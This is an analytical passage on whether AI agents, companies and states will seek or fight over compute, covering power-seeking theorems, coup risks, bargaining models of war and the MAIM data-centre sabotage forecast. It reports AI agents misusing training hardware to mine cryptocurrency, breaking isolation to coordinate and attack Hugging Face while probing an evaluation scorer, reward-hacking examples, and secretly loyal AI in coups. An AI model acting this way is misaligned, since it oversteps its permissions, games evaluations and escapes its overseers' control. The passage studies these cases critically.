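The "three in four" figure comes from counting over shuffled rewards. A government's aims aren't set by shuffling, so the figure doesn't give the chance that a government will fear or want a rival's cluster.

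### From wanting compute to taking it

A resource can be useful to an actor who never tries to get it. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad separates three claims that are easily confused. The table gives his names for them.

| Claim | Applied to compute |
|---|---|
| Goal Realization | Having more compute would help agents with many different goals. |
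| Goal Pursuit | Many intelligent agents are likely to try to get more compute. |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | They are likely to try so hard that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. |

Goal Realization is easy to accept, but it doesn't predict what an agent will do. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Gallow writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him too, but that he isn't likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. An agent that wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the milk by stopping to gather resources.

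Whether an actor tries to seize compute depends on its alternatives as well as on how much it wants compute. Suppose a cluster is worth 100 to an actor that can rent it for 60, for a gain of 40. If an attempt to seize it works half the time, and a failed attempt brings retaliation that does 80 in damage, the average gain from seizing it is (0.5 × 100) − (0.5 × 80) = 10, so the actor rents. If nobody will rent to it at any price, seizing the cluster becomes its best option. Export controls could therefore make force more attractive to a state without changing how much it wants compute.

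The counting argument has a separate weakness, because developers don't pick an AI system's goals at random. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates this with his own values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he would rob her if the two numbers were swapped. If blackmail and murder are added to his options, most ways of shuffling his values would make him some kind of criminal. But adding those options hardly raises his chance of becoming one, because neither his upbringing nor his reasoning shuffles his values.

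Thorstad also shows that the count can easily reverse. If the cluster example had nine idle outcomes instead of one, with the agent counting sheep in one, goats in another, and so on, nine of the 12 outcomes would require it to hand the cluster over. The best policy would then do so in three cases out of four. If such counts were a good guide, developers could remove the danger by giving agents enough harmless pastimes. It is more sensible to expect a sophisticated agent to treat counting goats as much the same as counting sheep. But then the number of outcomes doesn't predict what the agent will do, which undermines the original result because it was also a count of outcomes. A defender could say that the uses of a cluster differ from one another more than the ways of being idle do. That is plausible, but it is an assumption about what agents value that isn't part of the theorem.

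Gallow grants the random goals for the sake of argument and still finds less convergence than Bostrom. In the cluster example, the agent cares only about the outcome it ends up in. Gallow lets it care about everything that follows from an act, including what it does along the way, so an agent that loves calculating pi might not want to interrupt its sums to seize anything. In a one-off choice between two acts, random desires are then just as likely to favour either. With three or more acts, they lean towards the ones that leave less to chance. The reason is that the value of an act varies more from one set of desires to another when few outcomes are likely. On Gallow's assumptions, the spread is proportional to

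√(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

where each p is the probability of one outcome. An act with a certain outcome scores 1, while an act that could lead equally to any of four outcomes scores 0.5. The wider spread makes the certain act the best of the set more often, and the worst more often too. The effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the chances of being chosen are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. An attempt to seize someone else's data centre leaves a great deal to chance, so if anything this lean counts against it.

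He also finds biases towards keeping one's present desires and towards acts that allow more choices later, but none towards survival or resources as such.

### What survives of the argument

Gallow's analysis of one-off choices leaves out the main reason to acquire compute, which is to be in a better position later. For sequences of choices, he does find that agents lean towards having more options, and more compute usually means more options. He replies that more power doesn't always bring more options, since an agent that overpowered everyone else might have fewer because it would have nobody left to deal with. This seems a stronger reason to doubt that an agent would try to take over the world than to doubt that it would seek another thousand chips.

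Another reply is that a system's goals can be wrong without being random. Developers reward what they can measure, and systems sometimes learn to score well on the measure without doing what the developers wanted. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing fewer unwatered tomatoes and put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when its designers put it in a place with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such errors will continue, but says that none of the known examples is close to the scale that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires, and that many involve very simple systems. He thinks the arguments often describe a "wise fool" that is clever enough to overpower humanity but too crude to understand the reasons not to.

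As evidence, he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would consider infecting every living person with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that it could recognise a monstrous plan when somebody described one, but it is much weaker evidence about what a system will do when working alone with tools, partway through a long task, when nobody has asked it a moral question.

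Thorstad's reply about indifference is the most useful. He examines a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which an agent divides resources among the regions of a universe. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, it will take resources from there whenever that leaves it better off elsewhere. If it does care, it will still take them when the gain exceeds the most it could lose by neglecting the region. Thorstad finds this unsurprising and gives the example of coffee beans, which he grinds every morning because he cares little about their welfare. He adds that nothing in the model explains why designers would give humanity a low weight when they could just as well give it a high one.

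He is right about humanity, but his argument doesn't extend to someone else's server. Developers who work hard to make a system care about people may never think to make it care about a quota on a shared cluster. A forecast about compute only requires that the agent treat hardware that isn't its own, or that it holds for another purpose, as free to use. The agent needn't want to disempower anyone. This claim needs much less support than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and people can check it by watching what agents do.

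### What AI agents have done so far

In 2025, a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba reported that its AI agent, ROME, had used some of the hardware to mine cryptocurrency during training, though nobody had asked it to. The case is uncomfortably similar to Omohundro's chess robot, since mining turns computing power into money.

The resemblance may be superficial. The agent diverted hardware its developers had already given it, and mining used up that compute without gaining it any more. The case fits the instrumental argument only if the agent wanted the money for some further goal, which the report doesn't establish. The agent may have been trying out something it had learned from text about computers. The only first-hand account also comes from the developers. Human intruders mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines too, so the case depends on the developers having correctly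 traced the activity to the agent. If they did, it shows that a system in training can put compute to a use its owners didn't choose, but not that the system was seeking compute.

Varying the task would provide better evidence. Agents that gathered extra hardware only for tasks that needed it would be doing little more than following instructions too eagerly. It would look much more like instrumental convergence if they gathered it across many unrelated tasks, including ones that needed hardly any.

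A larger incident followed in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described the incident in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

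METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Bostrom expects agents to value information as a means to other ends, and these agents crossed a serious boundary to get it. The incident therefore gives some support to the idea that agents will pursue useful means in ways their developers didn't intend. But METR did not find that the agents attacked Hugging Face to get its hardware, so a forecaster who cites the incident as a fight over compute would be misdescribing it.

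The 700 agents amount to one case rather than 700 independent ones, because they were in the same evaluation and were sending each other messages. About 500 others in that evaluation didn't take part, and anyone who argues that capable agents will inevitably behave like this has to explain why. METR also had to infer the motive from what the agents wrote and did, which is presumably why its conclusion is about what "seemed" to drive them.

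### Companies and small groups

Companies buy compute because they expect to earn more from it than it costs, and that is enough to explain their demand. Demand is strong enough that the biggest buyers have been spending more than their operations bring in. Unlike Bostrom's paperclip-maker, though, a company stops buying when it expects the next chip to lose money. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use, which suggests that a company can want a great deal of compute without much wanting to own it.

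Companies seeking profit compete fiercely to get compute before their rivals by paying more, signing long contracts, or lobbying for permits and export licences. But profit is a poor motive for sabotaging a competitor's site, because the company's executives could go to prison and courts could seize its property.

A small group inside a government or company may instead want compute in order to rule. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) notes that seizing power has always required many people's help. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the state running, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a leader would need far fewer willing people. The paper describes three ways this could happen. Leaders might deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to them. Somebody might build in a secret loyalty that testers fail to notice. Or a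 few people might have sole access to systems much more capable than anyone else's, and use them to plan a takeover, develop weapons or break into computers.

Compute matters most when an actor seeks sole access to a model. A developer that has just trained a model has enough hardware to run many copies of it, and whoever controls that hardware can decide how many copies run and for whom. A head of government could take control by giving an order, or a chief executive could do so by changing who has permission to log in, and outsiders might see no struggle. The prediction that capable actors will seek control of compute is therefore hard to test, because a forecaster who watched only for break-ins at data centres would miss these cases.

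*AI-Enabled Coups* warns that AI systems could replace the people whose refusal now stops a coup. The danger depends on whether the systems become good enough to do so, and whether the remaining people would notice in time. Someone who expects armies and ministries to depend on human staff for decades will find it remote. Even someone who finds it likely has little reason to give a much higher probability on the sabotage question, because plotters would want the cluster in working order and a domestic coup isn't an attack by one state on another. A coup might still lead to an attack indirectly, if a rival government feared what the new rulers would do with their machines.

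### States

A state wants compute for its armed forces, its intelligence agencies and its economy. It also cares how much its rivals have, and the sabotage question depends mainly on that. Suppose that State A has 40 units of compute and State B has 60, with 30 of them at Northfield, the invented data centre from earlier. If State A destroys the site, it still has 40 units, so it can't train a better model, run more copies or sell more services than before.

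The simple instrumental argument therefore gives State A a reason to build, buy or steal compute, but not to bomb Northfield. Bostrom also says that an agent has reason to eliminate threats to itself. That would give State A a reason to attack only if it already regards Northfield as a threat.

If State A cares about its share of compute, however, it could gain by destroying Northfield, which would raise that share from 40 per cent to 40 ÷ 70, or about 57 per cent. It could reach the same share peacefully by building another 40 units, since 80 is also about 57 per cent of 140. Which option looks better depends on whether State A can get the chips, how long construction would take and how State B would respond. A state that can't buy chips and believes it has little time would find building much less attractive.

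US export controls on chips are good evidence that governments care about their rivals' compute as well as their own, because the United States accepts lost sales to hold other countries back. The controls support the claim that states will try to deny compute to one another. They only weakly support the claim that states would use force, because losing sales is much less serious than risking war.

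Governments also differ from the single-minded agents in the theorems. A president may want to strike while the generals doubt that it would work and the finance ministry worries about the markets. Such disagreements can prevent an attack that would look sensible for a unified actor, or cause one that wouldn't if a faction gains at home from a crisis abroad. Even a state that cares intensely about its share of compute would have reason to prefer a deal to an attack, if the two sides could find one and trust each other to keep it.

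## Whether rivals who want compute will fight over it

Two states that want the same chips can bid against each other, divide the supply or trade it for something else instead of fighting, and all of these usually do less damage than a war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) says the central puzzle about war in general is why two sides fight when both know beforehand that it will harm them and they could agree on terms instead. He objects that many well-known explanations show only why a state might find war attractive, and not what stopped the two sides from finding a settlement they both preferred.

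Suppose, for illustration, that State A and State B are dividing 100 units of chip production. If they fought, each would have an even chance of taking all 100, and the war would cost each of them the equivalent of 20 units. Fighting is then worth (0.5 × 100) − 20 = 30 units to each side, so any split that gives State A between 30 and 70 is better for both. More generally, if State A wins with probability p and the war costs the two sides a and b, as fractions of the prize, both prefer peace whenever

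p − a < State A's share < p + b

The range is as wide as the two costs combined, so a deal is always available if war costs anything. If State A's chance of winning rose to 0.8, the range would move up to 60–100 units without getting narrower, so a stronger state can demand more without having to fight for it.

The model treats each state as a single rational actor. Fearon leaves out leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, although he thinks such leaders matter greatly in practice. They would count the cost of war as less than 20 units, which would narrow or eliminate the range.

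### Why the two sides may miss a deal

One reason is that each side knows things the other doesn't. Suppose State A may have a secret way of disabling State B's defences, which would raise its chance of winning to 0.7 and the value of war to 50. If State B offers 50 units, State A will accept either way, and State B keeps 50. If State B offers only 30, State A accepts if it has no secret, and State B keeps 70. If State A does have the secret, it fights, and State B gets an average of 30 − 20 = 10. If State B is 80 per cent sure that there is no secret, the low offer is worth (0.8 × 70) + (0.2 × 10) = 58 to it, so it offers 30 and accepts a one-in-five risk of war.

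State A can't fix this by announcing that it has the secret, because it would claim to have the secret even if it didn't, in order to get 50 units instead of 30. Proving the claim could show State B which weakness to repair. Fearon's explanation requires both hidden information and a reason to lie about it, since honest rivals could share what they know.

A deal may also fail because the two sides can't divide the prize. Fearon finds this less convincing, because states can usually add side payments, take turns or draw lots. Compute is unusually easy to divide, by the chip or by the hour. Being first to build a much more powerful AI system looks harder to share. But Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that even then there is an agreement both sides would prefer to war. For example, a lottery with the same odds as the war would give each side the same chance of the prize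 without the destruction. However, the loser of the lottery could refuse to hand the prize over.

Powell concludes that the problem of indivisible prizes is a case of Fearon's remaining explanation, the commitment problem. Two states may know of a deal that both prefer to fighting but be unable to make it, because one would later have a reason to break it and nobody could force it to comply.

### When one side expects to grow weaker

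A preventive attack is one that a state makes because it expects to be weaker later, not because the other side is about to strike. Fearon thinks the rival's growing power, which people often cite, doesn't fully explain such attacks. The rising state doesn't want to be attacked while it is still weak, so it has a strong reason to offer its rival enough concessions to prevent an attack. A full explanation also has to show why it can't do this.

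Suppose, with invented numbers, that everything State A and State B compete for is worth 1 in the present and 9 in the future. If they fought a war now, State A would win with probability 0.5. The winner would get all of the present and future value, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.5. Attacking is therefore worth (0.5 × 10) − 0.5 = 4.5 to State A.

Now suppose that State B's data centre at Northfield will soon cut State A's chance of winning to 0.1. To avoid a war, State B could give State A the whole of the present, worth 1, and promise it a generous share of the future. But once State B was stronger, fighting would be worth (0.9 × 9) − 0.5 = 7.6 to it, so whatever it had promised, it wouldn't let State A have more than the remaining 1.4 of the future's 9. Peace can therefore give State A at most 1 + 1.4 = 2.4, so it attacks. Both states would have preferred to split everything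 equally and get 5 each, but State B couldn't bind itself to do so.

| State A's later chance of winning | Cost of war to each side | Value of attacking now | Most that peace can give | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.4 | State A attacks |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.1 | a bargain exists |
| 0.1 | 3 | 2 | 4.9 | a bargain exists |

With a cost of 0.5, State A attacks if its later chance of winning will be below one in three. The last row uses a higher cost as a stand-in for nuclear retaliation, and State A no longer does better by attacking. Once war costs each side 2 or more, no fall in State A's chances could make attacking better than the best available deal. The figures for peace are the most State B would concede. It might offer less, so the two states would still have to reach that deal.

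How suddenly the change comes matters as much as how large it is. Suppose State A's chance fell from 0.5 to 0.1 in eight steps of 0.05, with the future still worth 9 after each one. At the first step, peace could give State A up to 1 + (0.45 × 9) + 0.5 = 5.55, more than the 4.5 it would get by attacking. Peace could also give it more than attacking at every later step, even though State A ends up as weak as it would after one sudden fall.

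Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of war, including wars over things that affect the two sides' future strength, such as Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in 1967. Compute is also such a thing, because a state that gives up chips to keep the peace helps its rival train better models, and may then face a larger demand from a stronger opponent. It would be safer to concede something that doesn't add to the rival's power.

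He also argues that states may fight because peace can be expensive. A state that must spend heavily every year to deter its rival might prefer one costly war that removes the threat. Slantchev's *The Causes of War* (2005) also lists the costs of peace among the mechanisms that can lead rational states to fight. The argument is weaker for data centres than for armies, because the owner can rebuild a destroyed site, and the attacker would then have paid for the attack without ending the race.

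Sabotage is also more limited than the war in the example, where the winner takes everything. Suppose there are nine future years worth 1 each, and each state's share of a year equals its chance of winning a war at the time. A raid on Northfield that kept State A's chance at 0.5 instead of 0.1 for two years, roughly the time it takes to build a data centre, would gain it (0.5 − 0.1) × 2 = 0.8. If State A lost 0.5 by carrying out the raid, its net gain would be only 0.3. State B could prevent the raid by conceding slightly more than 0.3 now, without promising anything for later. An attacker loses less in a limited attack than in a war, but it also gains less, so a limited attack is easier to prevent with a concession.

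Forecasters can use the model to decide which facts should raise or lower an estimate that began with a base rate, but its arithmetic doesn't give them a probability. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Rivals can hide information and distrust each other's promises for decades without fighting.

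### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree with one another about nearly all of those facts as they apply to AI. The volume is a set of essays on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks. It comes from RAND, an American research organisation, and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Fearon wrote one of the essays, thirty years after his article on war.

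In his essay, Fearon disputes how far a state's position would fall if a rival reached AGI first. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so a weak nuclear state can resist a much stronger one. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even with a weaker army.

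AGI would change this only if it allowed either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. The attacker would need to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same moment, without being able to test the operation first. If the attack took a thousand independent steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be about 37 per cent. The defender could also add decoys, or choose its movements by tossing a coin, which even a very intelligent system couldn't predict without the physical details of the toss. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop someone from smuggling a bomb into a port.

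He makes an exception for AGI that could control people's minds, and he admits that a state whose weapons had become more vulnerable might take dangerous steps to protect them. But he objects to arguments that give AGI any power that physics allows. If such powers were coming, he says, the only rational course would be to destroy all AGI work worldwide, by force if necessary. A forecast that assumes such powers will therefore predict preventive attacks, regardless of its other assumptions.

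Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that anyone can set such limits. They discuss artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds humans, and suggest that we may be no better at guessing whether it could disarm a nuclear power than gorillas would be at guessing how humans might defeat them. That is a good reason to be less confident in Fearon's conclusion, although it doesn't support the opposite one. Fearon's point about untested operations also applies to the leaders who would have to order a disarming strike, since they couldn't know that it would work either.

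His argument is strongest against the fear of conquest. If a nuclear state can still protect its vital interests after losing the race, it has much less reason to start a war over the race. The argument applies less to a small attack. State B would be very unlikely to launch nuclear missiles over damage to Northfield's power supply, so State A might put the cost of a raid much nearer to 0.5 than to 3. Nuclear weapons should therefore make a preventive war between the United States and China very unlikely, but they protect less well against limited or deniable sabotage.

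### What leaders believe

Mueller argues that leaders act on their own estimates, so what they believe about AGI matters more for deterrence than what AGI will really do. In the worked example, if State A's later chance of winning would really be 0.4 but its leaders think it will be 0.1, they attack when they could have had a bargain. If they make the opposite mistake, they stay at peace when attacking would be their better option in the model. Even if Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, a government that doesn't believe him might still strike.

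Mueller writes that the AI race can lead to more conflict between states only if leaders become more interested in using force and deterrence also fails. Many discussions cover only leaders' interest in force, but they would still have to decide that an attack was worth its likely consequences. Mueller sorts the ways of dissuading them into protecting the targets, threatening retaliation and offering rewards for restraint. In the model, these respectively make an attack less likely to succeed, more harmful to the attacker, and less attractive compared with peace.

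He also points out that some ways of attacking AI targets would have very little downside for the attacker. If an attempt has almost no downside, a small chance of success may be enough to justify it. Secrecy reduces the downside further, because State B can't retaliate against an attacker it hasn't identified. These conditions favour covert sabotage over air strikes.

The state that is behind may not feel threatened. China's leaders, in Mueller's example, might let the Americans reach AGI first, copy the results and expect to put them to better use. They would then have good reason to spy on American laboratories but little reason to damage them. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. A state that already has AGI might itself be tempted to attack a rival that is making progress, to keep it from getting AGI too, and forecasts that cover only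 a desperate second-placed state omit this possibility.

Rendall and colleagues bring several of these considerations together. They discuss three dangers of an AI race, which are that a state might lose it, that it might start a war, and that humans might lose control of the AI. They give three reasons to doubt that the second danger would take the form of a preventive war:

- Policymakers have no experience of ASI and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction.
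- An attack on a rival's AI programme might not eliminate it.
- The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless.

Only the last of these seems likely to hold for long. Leaders who dismiss ASI as science fiction can quickly change their minds, and Rendall and colleagues themselves quote President Trump as saying that whoever wins AI wins. He could say that without believing in ASI, but he clearly thinks the technology is important. Doubt about whether a programme can be eliminated matters less to a government that would be content to delay it.

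On the other side, Rendall and colleagues observe that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They argue that a state might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody could stop its holder from getting its way. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The Cuban comparison is a little generous to their argument, because the crisis ended in a deal and because both governments could photograph missiles, whereas a self-improving AI system might look much like any other busy data centre.

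They also describe a route to war that doesn't require anyone to attack a data centre to slow AI. Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, whose status already divides China and the United States, and an AI race could make a crisis there more dangerous. For this reason, a forecaster should raise the probability of a war over Taiwan before raising the probability of sabotage with a documented motive.

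### Too little information or too little time

In her essay, Kreps argues that the main danger is hidden information. She thinks the riskiest time is the long period before AGI, which she expects to last another 15 to 30 years, because governments will suspect that their rivals are making progress but won't know how much. She compares this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A quicker and more open route to AGI might therefore be safer. She adds that AGI itself could help governments simulate a crisis and see how the other side would interpret their moves.

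Hidden information can cause wars in Fearon's model too, but removing it doesn't always prevent them. Powell's example is Britain in the 1930s. British officials began the decade unsure how much Hitler wanted, and offered him concession after concession. After he occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, they became more confident that they would rather fight him than satisfy him, so learning more about him made war more likely. Similarly, if State A found out exactly what State B was training at Northfield, it might relax, or it might discover that its own chance of winning really was about to fall to 0.1.

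Kreps's hope for better predictions also conflicts with Fearon's account of what AGI can do. He argues that nobody has the data to test forecasts of unique events such as wars between great powers, so it would be hard to tell good simulations from misleading ones. Kreps acknowledges that governments might trust such systems too much, and that a state might keep its work secret while others were open about theirs. The state that was ahead would have to benefit from openness, and she suspects that China, for one, might prefer secrecy.

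In his essay, Brundage disputes the speed of change. He predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable task that people do on a computer, better and more cheaply. The United States and the Soviet Union had years to develop hotlines, military contacts and a shared understanding of deterrence. With AI, he says, the balance could change within weeks or months. In the worked example, the eight small steps that never lead to an attack would become one large step that does. He calls the result "preemptive war", but he means an attack on a future threat, which most political scientists would call preventive.

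A sudden advance in software need not change military power as quickly because, as Fearon points out, someone still has to build the weapons, organise the factories and train the forces. Mueller likewise assumes that armies and economies will take more than a few years to adopt AGI widely after it arrives. Very rapid progress could also end before a rival had time to notice it, decide what to do and prepare an attack. The danger would be greatest if the change were fast enough to frighten State A but still left it time to act.

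Brundage also worries about a "flash war", in which automated military systems react to each other so quickly that people can't stop the escalation. Such a war might well destroy data centres, but it probably wouldn't count under the documented-motive wording, because nobody would have decided to slow an AI programme.

The commitment problem depends on whether a state could prove that it was keeping a promise, and the essays also differ on this. Kreps writes that AI has no visible indicators comparable to missile counts. Brundage is more hopeful, because large clusters of chips are hard to hide. Inspectors could estimate a country's computing capacity and ask it to account for most of its use. But he doubts that outside signs alone would show whether a cluster was doing civilian or military work. Tracking hardware might therefore let State B show that Northfield isn't growing, which would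 help if State A feared Northfield's size. It would do little to reassure State A about a new training method that needed no extra chips.

### Racing without attacking

Governments that fear a rival's progress can also try to outrun it. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model this choice for two countries. Each develops AGI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated one that neglects safety. The winner gets a reward of A and the other country gets B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one wins with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost, c, for the added danger. Each country will accelerate whatever the other does if

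(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. The left-hand side is then 0.25 × 8 = 2, and the average payoffs are as follows.

| What the countries do | Payoffs if c = 1 | Payoffs if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the baseline pace | 6 each | 6 each |
| Only one accelerates | 7 for the faster, 3 for the slower | 5 for the faster, 1 for the slower |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

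When the shared cost is 1, both countries accelerate and get 5 each, although they would get 6 each if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. When the cost is 3, neither gains by accelerating first, but each would still accelerate if it expected the other to. Being able to check what the other country was doing would help much more in the second case, because in the first a country would accelerate even if it knew its rival was holding back.

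In another version, the countries play round after round until AGI arrives. If they fix their pace at the start, both can stay at the baseline as long as

(r ÷ (1 − r)) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

Here r is the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. C is what a country earns in a round without AGI while both go slowly, and F is what it would earn by accelerating alone. With c at 1, the part in square brackets equals 1. Going slowly must then earn about 0.11 more per round than accelerating if r is 10 per cent, and 1 more if r is 50 per cent. Restraint therefore becomes harder to maintain as AGI gets closer. A threat to accelerate permanently after any breach can also help, but only if each country can detect a breach.

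In many repeated games, countries that care about the future cooperate more because they fear later punishment. But in the example of preventive war, caring about the future makes an attack more tempting. If State A valued the future at 1 instead of 9, attacking would be worth only 0.5, while peace could give it up to 1.6.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes both countries have the same information, beliefs and payoffs, assumptions that Kreps and Mueller reject. Abraham and colleagues also mention that the second country might benefit from the winner's work, which would raise B and capture Mueller's point about a China that is content to follow. If B rose from 2 to 8 in the example, the left-hand side of the first condition would fall to 0.5, and a shared cost of just 1 would end the prisoner's dilemma.

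The model doesn't include an option to attack. Instability between great powers appears only as part of the shared cost, so the result can't be used to answer the sabotage question or as evidence that the race will lead to war. Suppose we add an attack to the example. One country has already accelerated, c is 1, and attacking would be worth 4 on average to the second country. If the second country can accelerate too, it gets 5 by doing so and has no reason to attack. If it can't get the chips to accelerate, it gets only 3 from carrying on as it is, so attacking becomes its best option. A forecaster should therefore find out whether the state that fears falling behind can still get the hardware to keep up.

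## The forecast that rivals will sabotage data centres, premise by premise

The best-known forecast of conflict over compute is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states sabotage a rival's data centres, or threaten to, if the rival seems close to building artificial superintelligence (ASI). It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They named it after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also recommend it, and the director of the CAIS Action Fund describes their paper as "a call to action" in the fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*, but readers can judge the prediction without accepting the recommendation.

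### Why a state might sabotage an ASI project

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. They think a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could develop new weapons too quickly for any rival to keep up, and might even find a way around nuclear deterrence. They also think promises of restraint wouldn't reassure rivals. In their example, Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that a superintelligence was for peaceful purposes, and it would also be in danger if the Americans lost control of the system.

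The forecast's main concern is an "intelligence recursion", a stage in which AI systems do AI research without human help. Each generation could design a better one, so a lead of a few months might grow too large for anyone to close.

They also think sabotage is easy now. The most advanced systems need billions of dollars of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting all of this would take time and money that a developer in a race would rather spend on getting ahead.

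Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe how an attacker could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The rival has a chance to back down at each step.

The argument is that deterrence will follow, because a state that thinks its project will fail has little reason to begin. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME, predicts that MAIM will become "the default regime". If MAIM deterred every dangerous project, no state would have to attack a data centre to stop one, and the answer to the sabotage question would be "no". A forecaster who accepts the whole argument therefore still has to estimate how often the threats would fail.

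Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics rely too heavily on the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of revenge after an attack, whereas MAIM means disrupting a project before it finishes. They compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. This comparison supports their case less than it might seem to, because Iran, unlike the United States and China, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

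### Whether the lead would be decisive

If ASI brought only a modest advantage, few governments would risk a war to stop a rival from building it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that the gap between the leader and its closest rival will become large enough. They estimate that China was only about six months behind the United States in the years up to 2025. They also argue that China could probably steal an American model, and that nuclear powers could protect their weapons well enough to keep a credible deterrent.

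Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion would make the past gap a poor guide. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's essay explains why. The gap in ability is what matters, and the same lead in months can produce a small gap or a very large one. Suppose we could measure ability on a single scale. If ability doubled every year, a six-month lead would make the leader about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If ability doubled every month, the same lead would make the leader 64 times as capable.

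In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps rather than in such a jump, and to arrive much sooner in some fields than in others. Like Fearon, he expects a lead in AI to turn into other advantages only slowly. If he is right, there will be no single moment when an attack could save a state from domination.

The disagreement is mainly about how quickly AI systems would improve once they did the research themselves. Evidence from the years up to 2025 can't settle it, because people still did most of the research.

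Mazarr concedes that leaders could attack because they wrongly believed a sudden leap was coming, but he sees little sign of that belief in either government. He says most reports of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many American security analysts understand the stakes and that we should assume Chinese analysts do too. They add that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely prepare attacks on rivals' technology. Somebody therefore probably has a plan, but governments have planned many attacks on nuclear facilities that they never carried out.

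### Whether anyone could tell when to attack

A state that wants to stop a rival just before it becomes too powerful needs to know when that is. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), objected that this would be very hard to know. Each side would watch the other almost to the point of paranoia, and one of them might attack because it had misread what it saw.

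Hendrycks has suggested a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research as a red line, meaning a threshold that would trigger sabotage. He thinks the recursion, in which AIs develop better AIs, would take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) disagrees in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), which gives his own views rather than the institute's. He says that some people expect a recursion to go too fast for rivals to notice and respond, and that even a slower one would leave them very little room for error.

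He also doubts that the line is clear enough, because a developer could cross it so gradually that no single step seemed worth a war. If AI systems did 30 per cent of a laboratory's research one year, 45 per cent the next and 60 per cent the year after, a government that had tolerated 45 per cent would find it hard to justify an attack at 60. Moving the line earlier doesn't solve the problem, because a model trained to be good at programming will probably be better at AI research too. Developers can't reliably predict what their own models will be able to do, and a foreign government has less information than they do.

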